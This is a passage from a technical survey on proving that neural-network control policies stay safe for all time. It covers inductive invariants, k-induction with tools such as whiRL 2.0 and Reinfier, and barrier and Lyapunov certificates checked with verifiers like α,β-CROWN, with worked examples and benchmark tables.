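The cart-pole results in the previous section come from this algorithm, with a limit of nine steps. The requirement limited the pole's angle and also kept the cart within 1 unit of the centre. For the policy with two layers of 16 neurons, the table lists maximal invariants after one step for limits of 4.5, 6 and 9 degrees, and a minimal invariant after two steps for 18 degrees. For the policy with 32 neurons, it lists a minimal invariant after three steps for 4.5 degrees, found in 41 seconds.

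Several of these entries are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. The model allows cart positions up to 4.8 units from the centre, and a cart at rest at that distance stays there for the next step. So M(1) must contain states that violate the requirement, and a maximal invariant after one step should be impossible. An invariant for 4.5 degrees would also prove the 18-degree limit, yet the table lists a different invariant for that limit. The 32-neuron policy's run for 9 degrees ended after eight steps and 7,571 seconds with no invariant. Under the algorithm's rules, a run can end this way only if it finds a violation, which contradicts the proof for 4.5 degrees. The runs may have used a narrower state range than the printed one, or the table may contain errors. The argument for the algorithm is valid either way, but its results are weak evidence about these three policies.

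### Bending the state space

A template has to suit the task, and a box usually doesn't suit a moving system. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, train a second, invertible neural network to find a better shape. The network converts each state x into new coordinates z, and its inverse converts z back into x. The candidate set is always the cube in which every component of z is between −1 and 1. Training changes the coordinates until one step of the closed loop appears to map this cube into itself.

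The training procedure follows trajectories for three steps and penalises any that leave a slightly smaller cube. It samples points inside the cube and on its boundary, and uses gradients to look for the worst ones. Training does not prove that the system stays in the cube, so the proof comes from α,β-CROWN, which receives one function that converts z to x, applies the policy and the environment, and converts the result back to z. If α,β-CROWN proves that this function maps the cube into itself, a system that starts in the cube never leaves it, and the same is true of the corresponding curved region in the original state space.

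Song and colleagues applied the method to 45 policies that they had trained with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for cart-pole and 5 for a simplified aircraft with six state variables. It found a closed set for all 45. Their baseline found none, but they had adapted it from a method that normally adjusts the policy during the search, and they kept the policy fixed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the method is better.

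Before the search, experts had specified a preferred region for each task. The pendulum sets had between 52 and 73 per cent of that region's volume, the cart-pole sets between 4 and 150 per cent, and the aircraft sets about 0.02 per cent. The aircraft sets typically extend further than the preferred region in three of the six dimensions, but they are thin and tilted. They fill only about 0.3 per cent of the smallest box around them, so a method restricted to boxes would have little chance of finding them.

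These results establish closure, one of the three conditions. Song and colleagues do not require the set to contain a given X₀, so the guarantee covers only the starting states inside the set. They have to check separately that the set avoids the bad states. The model has no disturbance, and the invariant applies at the moments when the policy acts. Between those moments the state of a continuous plant can move slightly outside the set, so a full proof must also bound how far it moves outside.

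A developer who can still retrain the policy can also choose the set first and change the policy to fit it. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) starts from a polytope that the developer wants the system to stay in and trains the network until the polytope is invariant under every permitted disturbance. A regulator who receives a finished policy needs a method like that of Song and colleagues instead.

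### When no policy could succeed

If the search for an invariant fails, the cause may be the method, the policy or the task. Working backwards from the safe states can help to tell which. The procedure starts with all states that are not bad and discards those from which one step can leave the remaining set. It repeats this until there are no more states to discard. The remaining states form the largest safe set that the system never leaves.

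For the version of the running example with the stronger plant, x' = −1.5x + w, the procedure starts with |x| < 2. A state remains after the first round if 1.5|x| + 0.2 < 2, which means |x| < 1.2. The next rounds leave |x| < 0.67, then 0.31, then 0.07, and then no states. This policy therefore has no invariant, and disturbances can drive the system into a bad state from every starting state.

The lack of an invariant in this example comes from the policy. The plant is x' = x + 2.5u + w, and a different policy, u = −0.4x, would cancel the state completely, leaving only the disturbance w. The whole region |x| < 2 is a controlled invariant, meaning that each of its states has at least one permitted action that keeps the system inside the region.

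Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, compute such sets for systems in which a neural network describes part of the plant instead of the policy. They divide the state space into boxes and look for an action for each box that keeps all the box's states inside the remaining boxes. With linear bounds on the next state, whether an action works changes only when a bound crosses the edge of a box. The infinitely many possible actions therefore fall into finitely many groups, and testing one action from each group is enough. If a box fails, the algorithm halves it and tries again, down to a minimum size. Because there are finitely many boxes of that size, the algorithm always stops, though it may return the empty set.

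A companion calculation finds boxes from which every action eventually leads out of the permitted region. In a lane-keeping example with two state variables, computing the controlled invariant took less than four seconds even at the finest resolution. In another example, an agent moves through a turbulent flow described by a network with three layers of 256 neurons. The same computation took 80 seconds with 1,024 divisions per side and 34 minutes with 4,096. Some boxes remain undecided at every resolution, but their total area shrinks as the boxes get smaller. The method does not yet handle disturbances.

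A controlled invariant does not verify a policy, because the policy may choose an action that leaves the set. But no policy can be proved safe for unbounded time from a state outside every safe controlled invariant. The printed cruise-control start, with a gap of 30 metres and the ego vehicle 8 metres per second too fast, is such a state, so no template or amount of training could have produced a proof from there.

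### Could ordinary reachability tools do this?

Bacci and colleagues' method propagates sets and adds one test. Tools such as NNV, CORA and Verisig also compute a sequence of sets, so adding the same test might let them produce proofs that hold for all time. However, *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, describes NNV and Verisig 2.0 as "fundamentally limited to finite time horizons" because their approximation errors compound from step to step.

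That describes how people use the tools, but it is too strong as a claim about what is possible. As the growth of the crude bounds showed, the factor by which each step multiplies earlier errors is decisive. If a tool turns a bound r on the state into cr + d with c below 1, every interval with r ≥ d/(1 − c) is closed. The factor c is below 1 when the closed loop pulls states together faster than the tool spreads them apart. Linear bounds with α = 0.5 give c = 0.75, so they can prove closure in the running example even though they introduce an error at every step.

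Similar evidence exists for continuous-time plants. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses interval bounds to test whether the motion on every face of a box points inwards. If it does, the box is invariant, and continuing the same interval calculation produces a sequence of smaller invariant boxes, each inside the one before. In this case, running the reachability analysis for longer improves the result.

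One condition for the extra test is that each set must cover all successors of the whole previous set. The basic procedure described by Li and colleagues meets this condition because it repeats a one-step over-approximation. Tools that gain precision by relating later states directly to the starting state may not. Consider x' = x + 1 with a start at 0 and bad states from 10 upwards. A tool might give the loose bound 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 for step 1, then calculate the exact value 2 for step 2 directly from the start. Both results are correct, and the second set lies inside the first, but the system still reaches 10 at step 10. The inclusion doesn't prove the system safe because the tool never computed the successors of the spurious states in the first set. A true one-step calculation would give a set from 2 to 3 for step 2, and the test would correctly fail.

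A tool of this kind can still produce a candidate set, with a separate one-step query used to prove that the set is invariant. In the running example, starting from |x| ≤ 0.1, three steps give a bound of |x| ≤ 0.3625. Enlarging this by 20 per cent gives the candidate |x| ≤ 0.435. From any state in that set, one step leads to |x| ≤ 0.4175, so the set is an invariant.

An invariant argument also needs the same unsafe set and the same disturbance limits at every step. Akinwande and colleagues instead formally define the problem for their tool CLIPPER with a fixed horizon T and a separate unsafe set for each step up to T. The model also cannot contain variables that grow without bound, as the octagons in the cruise-control example showed. A user of a standard tool can sometimes remove them by rewriting the model in terms of distance and relative speed before the analysis.

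Among the competition problems, cart-pole looks promising for an inclusion test, because CORA's later sets may well fit inside earlier ones once the cart's position is bounded or left out. In the docking problem, the sets grow so quickly that no later set would fit inside an earlier one.

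## Proving safety from any k consecutive safe steps

Finding the right shape for an inductive invariant can take insight, as the cruise-control template did. With k-induction, the user can often keep a simple description of the safe states and reason about several steps at once. Engineers typically use k-induction to establish invariants for hardware and software, according to *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025).

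Write x → x' if the closed loop can move from x to x' in one step under some permitted disturbance. For a chosen k, a proof has two parts:

- Base case: if x(0) is in X₀ and x(0) → x(1) → … → x(k−1), then x(t) is outside B for t = 0, …, k − 1.
- Inductive step: if x(0) → x(1) → … → x(k), and x(t) is outside B for t = 0, …, k − 1, then x(k) is outside B.

The base case is bounded model checking from the starting states. The inductive step puts no condition on x(0) except that it is safe, so it applies to any k consecutive safe states anywhere in a run. By the base case, states 0 to k − 1 are safe, so state k is safe. States 1 to k are then safe, so state k + 1 is safe, and so on forever.

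With k = 1, the inductive step requires that no safe state lead directly to a bad one. The running example meets this condition, because |x| < 2 implies |x'| < 1.2, but cruise control does not. A larger k makes the condition easier to meet, because a counterexample must include a longer run of safe states before the bad one, and the policy must have chosen every action in that run.

### Four states and a loop

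Consider a system with four states, 0, 5, 6 and 7. It starts in state 0, which leads only to itself. State 5 leads to 6, state 6 leads to the bad state 7, and nothing leads to 5. The system is safe because it never leaves state 0, but the inductive step does not succeed at once:

- k = 1 fails, because 6 is safe and leads to 7.
- k = 2 fails, because 5 and 6 are both safe and lead to 7.
- k = 3 succeeds. Three safe states before 7 would have to end in 5 and 6, and no state leads to 5.

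The system cannot reach 5 or 6, so the two failures do not reveal a fault in it. A failed inductive step is therefore inconclusive unless its counterexample begins in a starting state.

If state 5 also leads to itself, the system is still safe, but the run 5, 5, …, 5, 6, 7 can contain any number of safe states, so the inductive step fails for every k. One remedy is to prove the stronger claim that the system never enters 5, 6 or 7. This succeeds with k = 1 because {0} is an inductive invariant.

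Another remedy is to exclude runs that repeat a state, since a shortest run to a bad state never repeats one. The longest run into 7 is then 5, 6, 7 again, so k = 3 succeeds. This always works for some k if the system has finitely many states. With real-valued states it may never work, because an endless chain of different unreachable states, rather than the loop, could lead to 5.

### The invariant inside a k-induction proof

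Suppose each step of a closed loop rotates a two-variable state by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.8. Both variables start between −0.5 and 0.5, and a state is bad if either variable has absolute value 1 or more. The state (0.9, 0.9) is safe, but one step moves it onto an axis at distance 0.9 × √2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.02 from the origin, which is bad. The proof therefore fails for k = 1, because a bad state can follow a safe one.

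Two steps rotate the state by 90 degrees, which maps the safe square onto itself, and shrink it by a factor of 0.64. Every safe state is therefore safe again two steps later, and k = 2 succeeds. (For the base case, one step from the starting square leads to a value of at most 0.57.)

Every k-induction proof contains an inductive invariant, which is the set of safe states from which the next k − 1 steps are also safe under any disturbance. In the four-state system this set is {0}. In the rotating system it is an octagon, formed by cutting the corners off the square. The user describes only the square, and the octagon's other four sides come from requiring the next step to be safe too.

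The query needs k linked copies of the policy, as in bounded model checking. Its first state can be any safe state, not just a starting state, so the initial bounds on the neurons are wider and fewer neurons can be fixed as active or inactive before the search begins.

### Proving that something eventually happens

Amir and colleagues added k-induction to whiRL, the tool that had checked the Aurora congestion controller for a fixed number of steps. Their version, whiRL 2.0, starts with k = 1 and sends Marabou two queries in turn. The first, bounded model checking, searches for a violation that starts from an initial state, and finding one refutes the property. The second, k-induction, searches for a violating run that may start from any state, and the property is proved if none exists. If neither query settles the property, the tool increases k by 1 and tries again until it reaches a time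 limit.

They used the same idea for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A run violates such a property if it contains only finitely many good states. From some point on, none of its states is good, so it contains k non-good states in a row for every k. It is therefore enough to find one k for which the following has no solution:

x(1) → x(2) → … → x(k), with none of x(1), …, x(k) good.

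Every run then includes a good state at least once in every k steps, forever. In the running example, suppose the allowed states are |x| ≤ 5 and the good ones are |x| ≤ 1. From x = 5, the largest possible values of |x| over the next three steps are 2.7, 1.55 and 0.975. A run can therefore have at most three non-good states in a row, so k = 4 gives a proof.

Consecutive Aurora inputs share nine of their ten observations, and whiRL 2.0 requires them to agree on those nine. With three measurements per observation, five consecutive inputs therefore contain 14 × 3 = 42 different numbers instead of 5 × 30 = 150. This requirement rules out many impossible runs, but the five copies of the network still have a total of 240 hidden neurons.

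Amir and colleagues report two liveness proofs for Aurora. The first shows that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if every observation has almost no delay and no lost packets. This proof used k = 2 and took a few seconds. The second shows that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if delay is also low but packets leave the sender at least twice as fast as they arrive, which indicates heavy loss. This proof used k = 5 and took about four and a half hours on a six-core desktop computer.

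### A dispute over the Aurora proofs

Later work contradicts both results. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reinfier, a tool that also combines bounded model checking with k-induction and can use Marabou, among other verifiers. Reinfier falsified the heavy-loss property that whiRL 2.0 had reported as proved. According to Yang and colleagues, whiRL's developers confirmed that their papers contained a mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the property.

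Their comparison lists the property about excellent conditions as "falsified" for both tools. This matches the original whiRL's finding that Aurora could lower its rate to the minimum and keep it there, but conflicts with the later proof at k = 2. Reinfier did prove a weaker property, that Aurora eventually raises or lowers its rate.

Aurora can violate the heavy-loss property if it fails to lower its rate after ten identical observations. If the next observation is also the same, the network's input does not change, so Aurora makes the same decision again. The model allows this to continue forever because it does not calculate how Aurora's rate affects packet loss.

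Reinfier's own result also warrants caution, because its liveness query excludes runs that repeat a state. Any counterexample is therefore a finite run, which alone cannot refute an "eventually" claim. Still, the reported confirmation of a mistake is enough reason not to rely on the k = 5 proof. The dispute concerns the formula that the tool received, so it does not affect the principle of k-induction.

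### Binary search for a guarantee that holds

If a property fails, a weaker version may still hold, and whiRL 2.0 can search for the strongest version that does. For example, Aurora should never lower its rate at the next decision under excellent conditions, but it sometimes does. The tool then uses binary search to bound the decrease. It starts with one output value that is possible and a lower one that is impossible, and repeatedly tests their midpoint. If some permitted input gives an output that low, the midpoint replaces the possible value. Otherwise, it replaces the impossible one. The search stops when the two values are close enough, which takes a few seconds.

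Amir and colleagues apply the same procedure to the inputs to find how severe the loss must be before Aurora always lowers its rate. The tool fixes an upper limit on the sending ratio, the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive, and searches for the lower limit. Binary search is valid here because raising the lower limit only removes inputs, so a property that holds at one lower limit also holds at every higher one.

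Reinfier extends the search to several parameters and calls the values at which the verdict changes "breakpoints". With an upper limit of 100, it found that Aurora always lowers its rate at the next decision only if every recent sending ratio is at least about 50.11. A binary search between 1 and 100 would first test 50.5, which passes, then 25.75, 38.1 and 44.3, which all fail. If delay is low because the network discards packets instead of queueing them, a ratio of 50 means that it loses about 98 per cent of them.

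Yang and colleagues report the same threshold for the "eventually" version of the property. One possible explanation is that the hardest case is a constant history, in which one wrong decision repeats forever. Another is that both queries covered just one decision, so "next" and "eventually" mean the same thing.

The results of these searches, which Amir and colleagues call invariants, are facts about single decisions. They hold at every step because every possible input is a starting state in the Aurora model. In a system with a restricted starting set, a range of inputs would also have to pass the closure test before it could support a proof for all time steps.

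The searches also revealed differences between several copies of Aurora that Amir and colleagues had trained to a similar average reward. Some copies failed to lower the rate only if the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, the failures depended on the absolute size of the ratios.

### Video streaming and job scheduling

The original whiRL had neither proved nor refuted that Pensieve, the video-streaming policy, reduces the resolution when downloads are slow. whiRL 2.0 proved a version of this property with k = 1 in about 20 minutes.

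The formal property is narrower than that description. It assumes that the last eight pieces of video all took the same time to download, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which gives 111 cases. It requires only that some lower resolution score higher than the top one. So the result shows that Pensieve does not pick the highest resolution in these cases, but it does not cover downloads whose speed varies. Since k is 1, each query is in effect about a single decision.

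The analysis of DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster, needed no induction. DeepRM's inputs are the processor and memory capacity in use and a queue of up to five jobs, and it either schedules one of the jobs or waits. It should clearly wait when no capacity is free, but the original whiRL had found cases where DeepRM did not.

Amir and colleagues explained these failures with abstraction, which lets the user remove input fields from the query by allowing them to take any value. Each abstract state then stands for many real states, and one abstract state can lead to another if any real state in the first can lead to any real state in the second. Because this is an over-approximation, a proof for the abstract system also holds for the real one.

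With the capacity fields removed, whiRL 2.0 proved within seconds that DeepRM always prefers scheduling the second job to waiting if all the jobs in the queue are identical. So DeepRM never makes waiting its first choice when it has such a queue and no free capacity. The earlier counterexamples were typical of a poor policy.

### A spacecraft that must approach its target

Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, applied k-induction to a version of the spacecraft-docking task. They wanted to prove that the craft eventually reaches its target. A common way to prove this is to find a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. Distance alone does not work, because the craft may first have to stop moving away. They used two quantities, the distance |x| + |y| and the speed |vₓ| + |v_y|, and checked that after k steps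 at least one is lower by more than a fixed amount ε.

If the distance never fell, the speed would have to fall by more than ε repeatedly. The initial speed is at most 0.4 in this measure, so with ε = 0.01, for example, this could happen at most 39 times. The distance must therefore fall at some point.

Mandal and colleagues divided the states into 71 regions, and Marabou proved the k-step property in all of them. The regions covered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Each region took between 0.02 seconds and 72 minutes, and regions near the target were the hardest.

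The proof depended on changes to the policy. The original network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the craft moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps. The researchers reduced each layer to 20 neurons, switched to ReLUs and rewarded the policy for reducing |x| + |y|. The new policy took a more direct path, so a smaller k was enough.

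This does not prove that the craft docks, because it may begin to approach and then turn away. Mandal and colleagues leave to future work the proof that it keeps approaching. The argument also applies the k-step property repeatedly, so unless an invariant guarantees that the craft stays within the states they checked, the conclusion holds only for runs that stay within them.

### k-induction with certificates

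Recent work combines k-induction with certificates, which are functions on states whose one-step properties imply a property of whole trajectories. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network V as the certificate. V must be at most 0 on starting states and above (k − 1)ε on unsafe states. It may rise by up to ε in one step, but it must never be higher than it was k steps earlier.

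With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, a run that starts with V ≤ 0 has V ≤ 0.1 after one step and V ≤ 0 again after two, so it never reaches the unsafe states, where V is above 0.1. For a nonlinear system with two variables and no learned policy, Wooding and colleagues found such a V using a neural network with four hidden neurons. This V failed the conventional test, which requires that V never rise.

That failure does not show that k = 2 was necessary. An inductive invariant requires only that once V is at or below 0, it stays there. At the reported counterexample, V as computed from the printed formula rises from about −0.201 to −0.198, which breaks the conventional rule but is still well below 0.

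In principle, k = 1 is always enough to certify a safe system. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states a standard theorem that, for any k, a system is safe against all permitted disturbances exactly when it has a k-inductive certificate. With a larger k, a simpler function may work as the certificate, but each query has to cover more steps.

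## Barrier and Lyapunov functions checked by neural-network verifiers

A certificate with k = 1 describes an inductive invariant by a formula that gives every state a number. The invariant is the set of states whose number is below a threshold. If the formula is a neural network, this set can take almost any shape, and gradient descent can adjust that shape. The two main kinds of certificate are barrier functions, which prove that the system avoids the bad states, and Lyapunov functions, which prove that it settles at a chosen state.

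### Barrier functions

A barrier function b satisfies three conditions:

- Start: b(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- Bad states: b(x) > 0 for every bad state x.
- Step: if b(x) ≤ 0, then b(x') ≤ 0 for every next state x' that a permitted disturbance allows.

These conditions make the set of states with b(x) ≤ 0 an inductive invariant, so the system never enters a bad state. Each condition is an inequality over a single state, or over a state and one disturbance.

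In the running example, b(x) = x² − 1 satisfies all three conditions. Starting states have x² ≤ 0.16, so b is at most −0.84. Bad states have x² ≥ 4, so b is at least 3. If b(x) ≤ 0, then |x| ≤ 1, so the next state has |x'| ≤ 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and b(x') is at most −0.51. This proves that the system is safe for all time.

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter step condition, b(x') ≤ b(x), so b may never rise. The condition is linear in the coefficients of b, which makes a polynomial b easier to search for, but it works poorly with disturbances. For example, from x = 0, a disturbance of 0.2 raises x² − 1 from −1 to −0.96. No other polynomial would work in this example. Disturbances can take the state from any point strictly between −0.4 and 0.4 to any other and back, so b would have to be constant there, and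 a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from an equilibrium x*, a state in which it would stay if nothing disturbed it. V is 0 at x* and positive everywhere else, and every step reduces it by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

Applying this inequality t times gives V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x(0)), which shrinks towards 0, so the state approaches x*. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to x*. In the running example without its disturbance, x' = 0.5x, so V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at every step and κ = 0.75.

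A Lyapunov function V also proves safety if, for some level ρ, V is below ρ at every starting state and at least ρ at every bad state. Since V never increases as the system runs, the system can't reach a bad state. Many tasks don't need the additional guarantee of convergence. A cruise controller, for instance, must avoid a crash but may follow at a varying distance.

With a disturbance, the running example can't converge to 0, because the next gust may push it away again. Li and colleagues handle this case by adding a term that depends only on the disturbance:

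V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, the set V(x) ≤ ρ is closed for every ρ ≥ ν/κ, since (1 − κ)ρ + ν is then at most ρ. In the running example, xw ≤ 0.25x² + w², so

(0.5x + w)² ≤ 0.5x² + 2w².

This gives κ = 0.5 and ν = 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, so any ρ ≥ 0.16 works. The smallest set, given by ρ = 0.16, is |x| ≤ 0.4, which is exactly the reachable set.

### One graph for policy, environment and certificate

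To check these inequalities, a verifier has to bound an expression such as

F(x) = V(f(x, π(x))) − (1 − κ)V(x).

Li and colleagues build F as a computation graph, a network of elementary operations. The policy maps the state x to an action, the environment's update maps x and the action to the next state, and V is evaluated at the next state. A second branch evaluates V at x, and a final node subtracts this value from the first. The graph therefore contains one copy of the policy and two of the certificate V. α,β-CROWN can propagate linear bounds through the whole graph because it handles products, divisions, sines and other common operations as well as neural networks. If the upper bound on F is at most 0 everywhere in a box, the decrease condition holds there.

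For the barrier function b(x) = x² − 1, the step query is whether b(x') can be positive when |x| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2. With the slope α = 0.5, the linear bounds from the earlier sections give |x'| ≤ 0.95, so b(x') is at most about −0.1 and a single pass proves the condition. With α = 0, they give only |x'| ≤ 1.2, so the verifier would have to tune α or split the interval.

General-purpose verifiers already handle queries of this kind, with no special machinery for time. Ladner and colleagues describe LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark in the 2026 competition that concerns the stability of a neural controller for a drone moving in a vertical plane. A small ReLU network approximates the drone's physics, so ReLUs are the only non-linear operations in the graph. Each query covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. A full proof would need rings that cover the whole region, and it would apply only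 to the approximate physics.

Continuous-time plants require more work. There the decrease condition concerns the rate at which V changes, which is the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity of the state. Li and colleagues extend the graph with nodes that compute the gradient, and the verifier then has to bound a product of two uncertain quantities. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

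pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀.

The right-hand side is linear, so the usual bound propagation can handle it. Three similar inequalities use the other combinations of limits, and the four together are called the McCormick envelope. The envelope is loose when both ranges are wide.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) explains that the usual continuous-time derivative conditions do not apply to ReLU certificates, because these have no gradient at the kinks where a neuron switches on or off. An earlier exact method handles the kinks by listing how the network's linear pieces can meet along the boundary of the invariant, which is the step that takes the most computation. Discrete-time conditions need no gradient because they compare two values of the certificate.

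### States outside the box

α,β-CROWN accepts boxes as input regions, but a Lyapunov function usually works only on a curved region inside the box. At a corner of the box, a pole may already be leaning far over and falling fast, and no policy could save it. Li and colleagues note that a check of the decrease condition over the whole box is therefore likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

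They restrict the claim to S, the states in the box D with V(x) < ρ, and ask the verifier to prove that every x in D satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside S.
- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x' is in D.

The next state x' must stay in D because training controls V only inside D. Suppose D is the interval from −1 to 1, and the trained V happens to be very low at x = 3. A step from 0.9 to 3 would reduce V but take the system outside the region that the verifier checked. If the second condition holds in full, x' is in D and V(x') < ρ, so x' is in S again and the induction continues.

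In continuous time, the state cannot leave the box without crossing one of its faces, so the verifier only has to check that the motion does not point outwards on the parts of each face where V is low.

After the proof, a developer can try a larger ρ. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this repeatedly and certifies regions that extend beyond the training domain, without retraining either network.

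### The equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V(x) and V(x') are both 0, so any error in the bounds can make V appear to increase there. In the running example without disturbance, with V(x) = x², suppose a verifier bounds V(x') and V(x) separately. On the interval from −h to h, V(x') can be as large as 0.25h² and V(x) as small as 0. The computed upper bound on V(x') − V(x) is therefore positive however small h is, so splitting the interval never finishes the proof. On an interval from a to c with a > 0, the same bounds prove that V decreases if 0.25c² < a², or c < 2a. Eight such intervals can cover the states from 0.01 to 1, but reaching 0 would take infinitely many.

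One remedy is to let the inequality fail by a small tolerance. An example in Li and colleagues' tutorial uses κ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.000001. V is then guaranteed to fall eventually to about 0.00001, by the same argument as for disturbances. This is weaker than convergence but enough for most purposes.

Another option is to leave a small region around the equilibrium, V(x) < c₁, out of the check. In continuous time, the remaining conditions prove that every trajectory enters this region and stays there. In discrete time, a state inside this region might jump out of S in one step, so the verifier must also rule that out. This is usually easy, because the condition V(x') < ρ holds by a wide margin near the equilibrium.

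To prove convergence all the way to the equilibrium, the developer can treat the hole around it separately. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does so for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The solver dReal, which decides formulas over real numbers up to a small numerical tolerance, checked the Lyapunov conditions away from the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, the system behaves almost like its linear approximation, whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts (−7.4 or less), so small deviations die out.

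The condition that V is positive away from the equilibrium has the same difficulty, but the network's design can guarantee it. The structured networks in the 2026 work on control Lyapunov functions satisfy it for any weights, so the verifier has one fewer condition to check. A barrier proof avoids the difficulty because the barrier function does not have to decrease at the centre of the invariant.

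### Training a certificate

Before neural certificates, certificates were usually polynomials found by sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This requires the dynamics to be polynomial too. A neural certificate can handle other dynamics, but it has to be correct at every state, and training only minimises the average error over samples.

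Counterexample-guided training alternates between a learner and a checker. The learner adjusts the certificate, and often the policy too, until the conditions hold at all sampled states. The checker then searches for a state that violates them, using gradient search or a solver. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the learner runs again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain.

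Li and colleagues report that the method usually needs a carefully chosen starting point, and that the certificate it finds may still be hard to verify. A network can satisfy an inequality everywhere, but by such a small margin that the verifier has to split the space into millions of boxes to prove it.

Single counterexamples also give the learner little information, since correcting one state may move the violation to its neighbour. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a probabilistic search to find whole regions of violating states and feeds them back to the learner. A Hamilton–Jacobi certificate estimates the smallest safety margin the system will have during the rest of a run. On all the benchmarks, the resulting certificates covered larger areas and took less time to train. The method also succeeded on complex tasks where training with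 individual counterexamples failed.

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the training objective. It divides the domain into boxes, and for each box α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the quantity that must be positive. The loss is the average amount by which these bounds fall below 0. The bounds can be differentiated with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can raise them directly. The method splits boxes whose bounds stay negative to get tighter bounds later.

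A loss of 0 on boxes that cover the domain amounts to a proof, apart from rounding errors, while a loss of 0 on sampled states does not rule out violations between the samples. On the planar drone, α,β-CROWN verified a model from certified training five times faster than one trained on counterexamples.

Both methods work best when the policy can be changed along with the certificate. If the policy is already trained and fixed, only the certificate can be adjusted. The mathematics is the same, but no certificate exists if the closed loop is unsafe, and a policy trained only for reward may be safe by too small a margin to verify. Most of the strongest results below come from controllers trained together with their certificates, so a verifier would do less well on an arbitrary policy.

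### How far the proofs reach

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) study how the size of the certificate affects the computation needed to verify it. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex they compute linear bounds on the barrier network, its gradient and the dynamics. If the bounds are inconclusive, they split the simplex along its longest edge.

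| Barrier network, neurons per layer | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

Each row is a different system, and the method verified the whole state space in all six. It ran on a modest graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The last row took the longest although its network is among the smallest, so the system and its barrier can affect verification time more than the number of neurons does.

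These certificates are control barrier functions, whose step condition has to hold only for the best available action, so they establish only controlled invariants. Verifying a policy requires replacing that action in the condition with π(x), which adds the policy network to the graph.

State dimension has been the main limit on verifying Lyapunov functions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on systems with two state variables. Its three six-variable systems passed empirical tests, but full formal verification failed because the bounds on the gradient product were too loose. The verifier did prove that the set V(x) ≤ 0.2 is invariant for one of them, the planar drone, and this is the property that matters for safety. Training also produced a working controller for a three-dimensional drone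 with twelve state variables, but longer searches often still found counterexamples to its certificate.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, address the loose bounds by using networks whose steepness is limited by design. They use this limit to bound the second and third derivatives of V, which makes the approximation on each cell more accurate. If a verifier uses only the range of a function over a cell, its error is roughly proportional to the cell's width r. With a linear approximation and a bound on the second derivative, the error is proportional to r². Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 allows cells 0.1 wide instead of 0.01, so a system with six variables needs about a million cells instead of a trillion.

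The next table gives their results for two-layer certificates on one high-end graphics card. The time is for checking the decrease condition, which is by far the hardest condition for the larger systems. Ranges reflect different limits on steepness.

| System | State variables | Time | Share of the state box in the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 72% |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 1.9 s | 62% |
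| Third-order system | 3 | 1.2 to 1.3 s | 40% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 11 to 18 s | 5.4% |
| Planar drone | 6 | 5 to 8 min | not reported |
| Robot arm | 8 | 5 to 9.5 h | not reported |

Every proof succeeded for all four random seeds. The guarantees hold under disturbances, though some are small, such as the force on the arm's tip, which is at most 0.025 newtons. Disturbances prevent the state from converging exactly to the equilibrium, so the proofs show that it ends up nearby and stays there.

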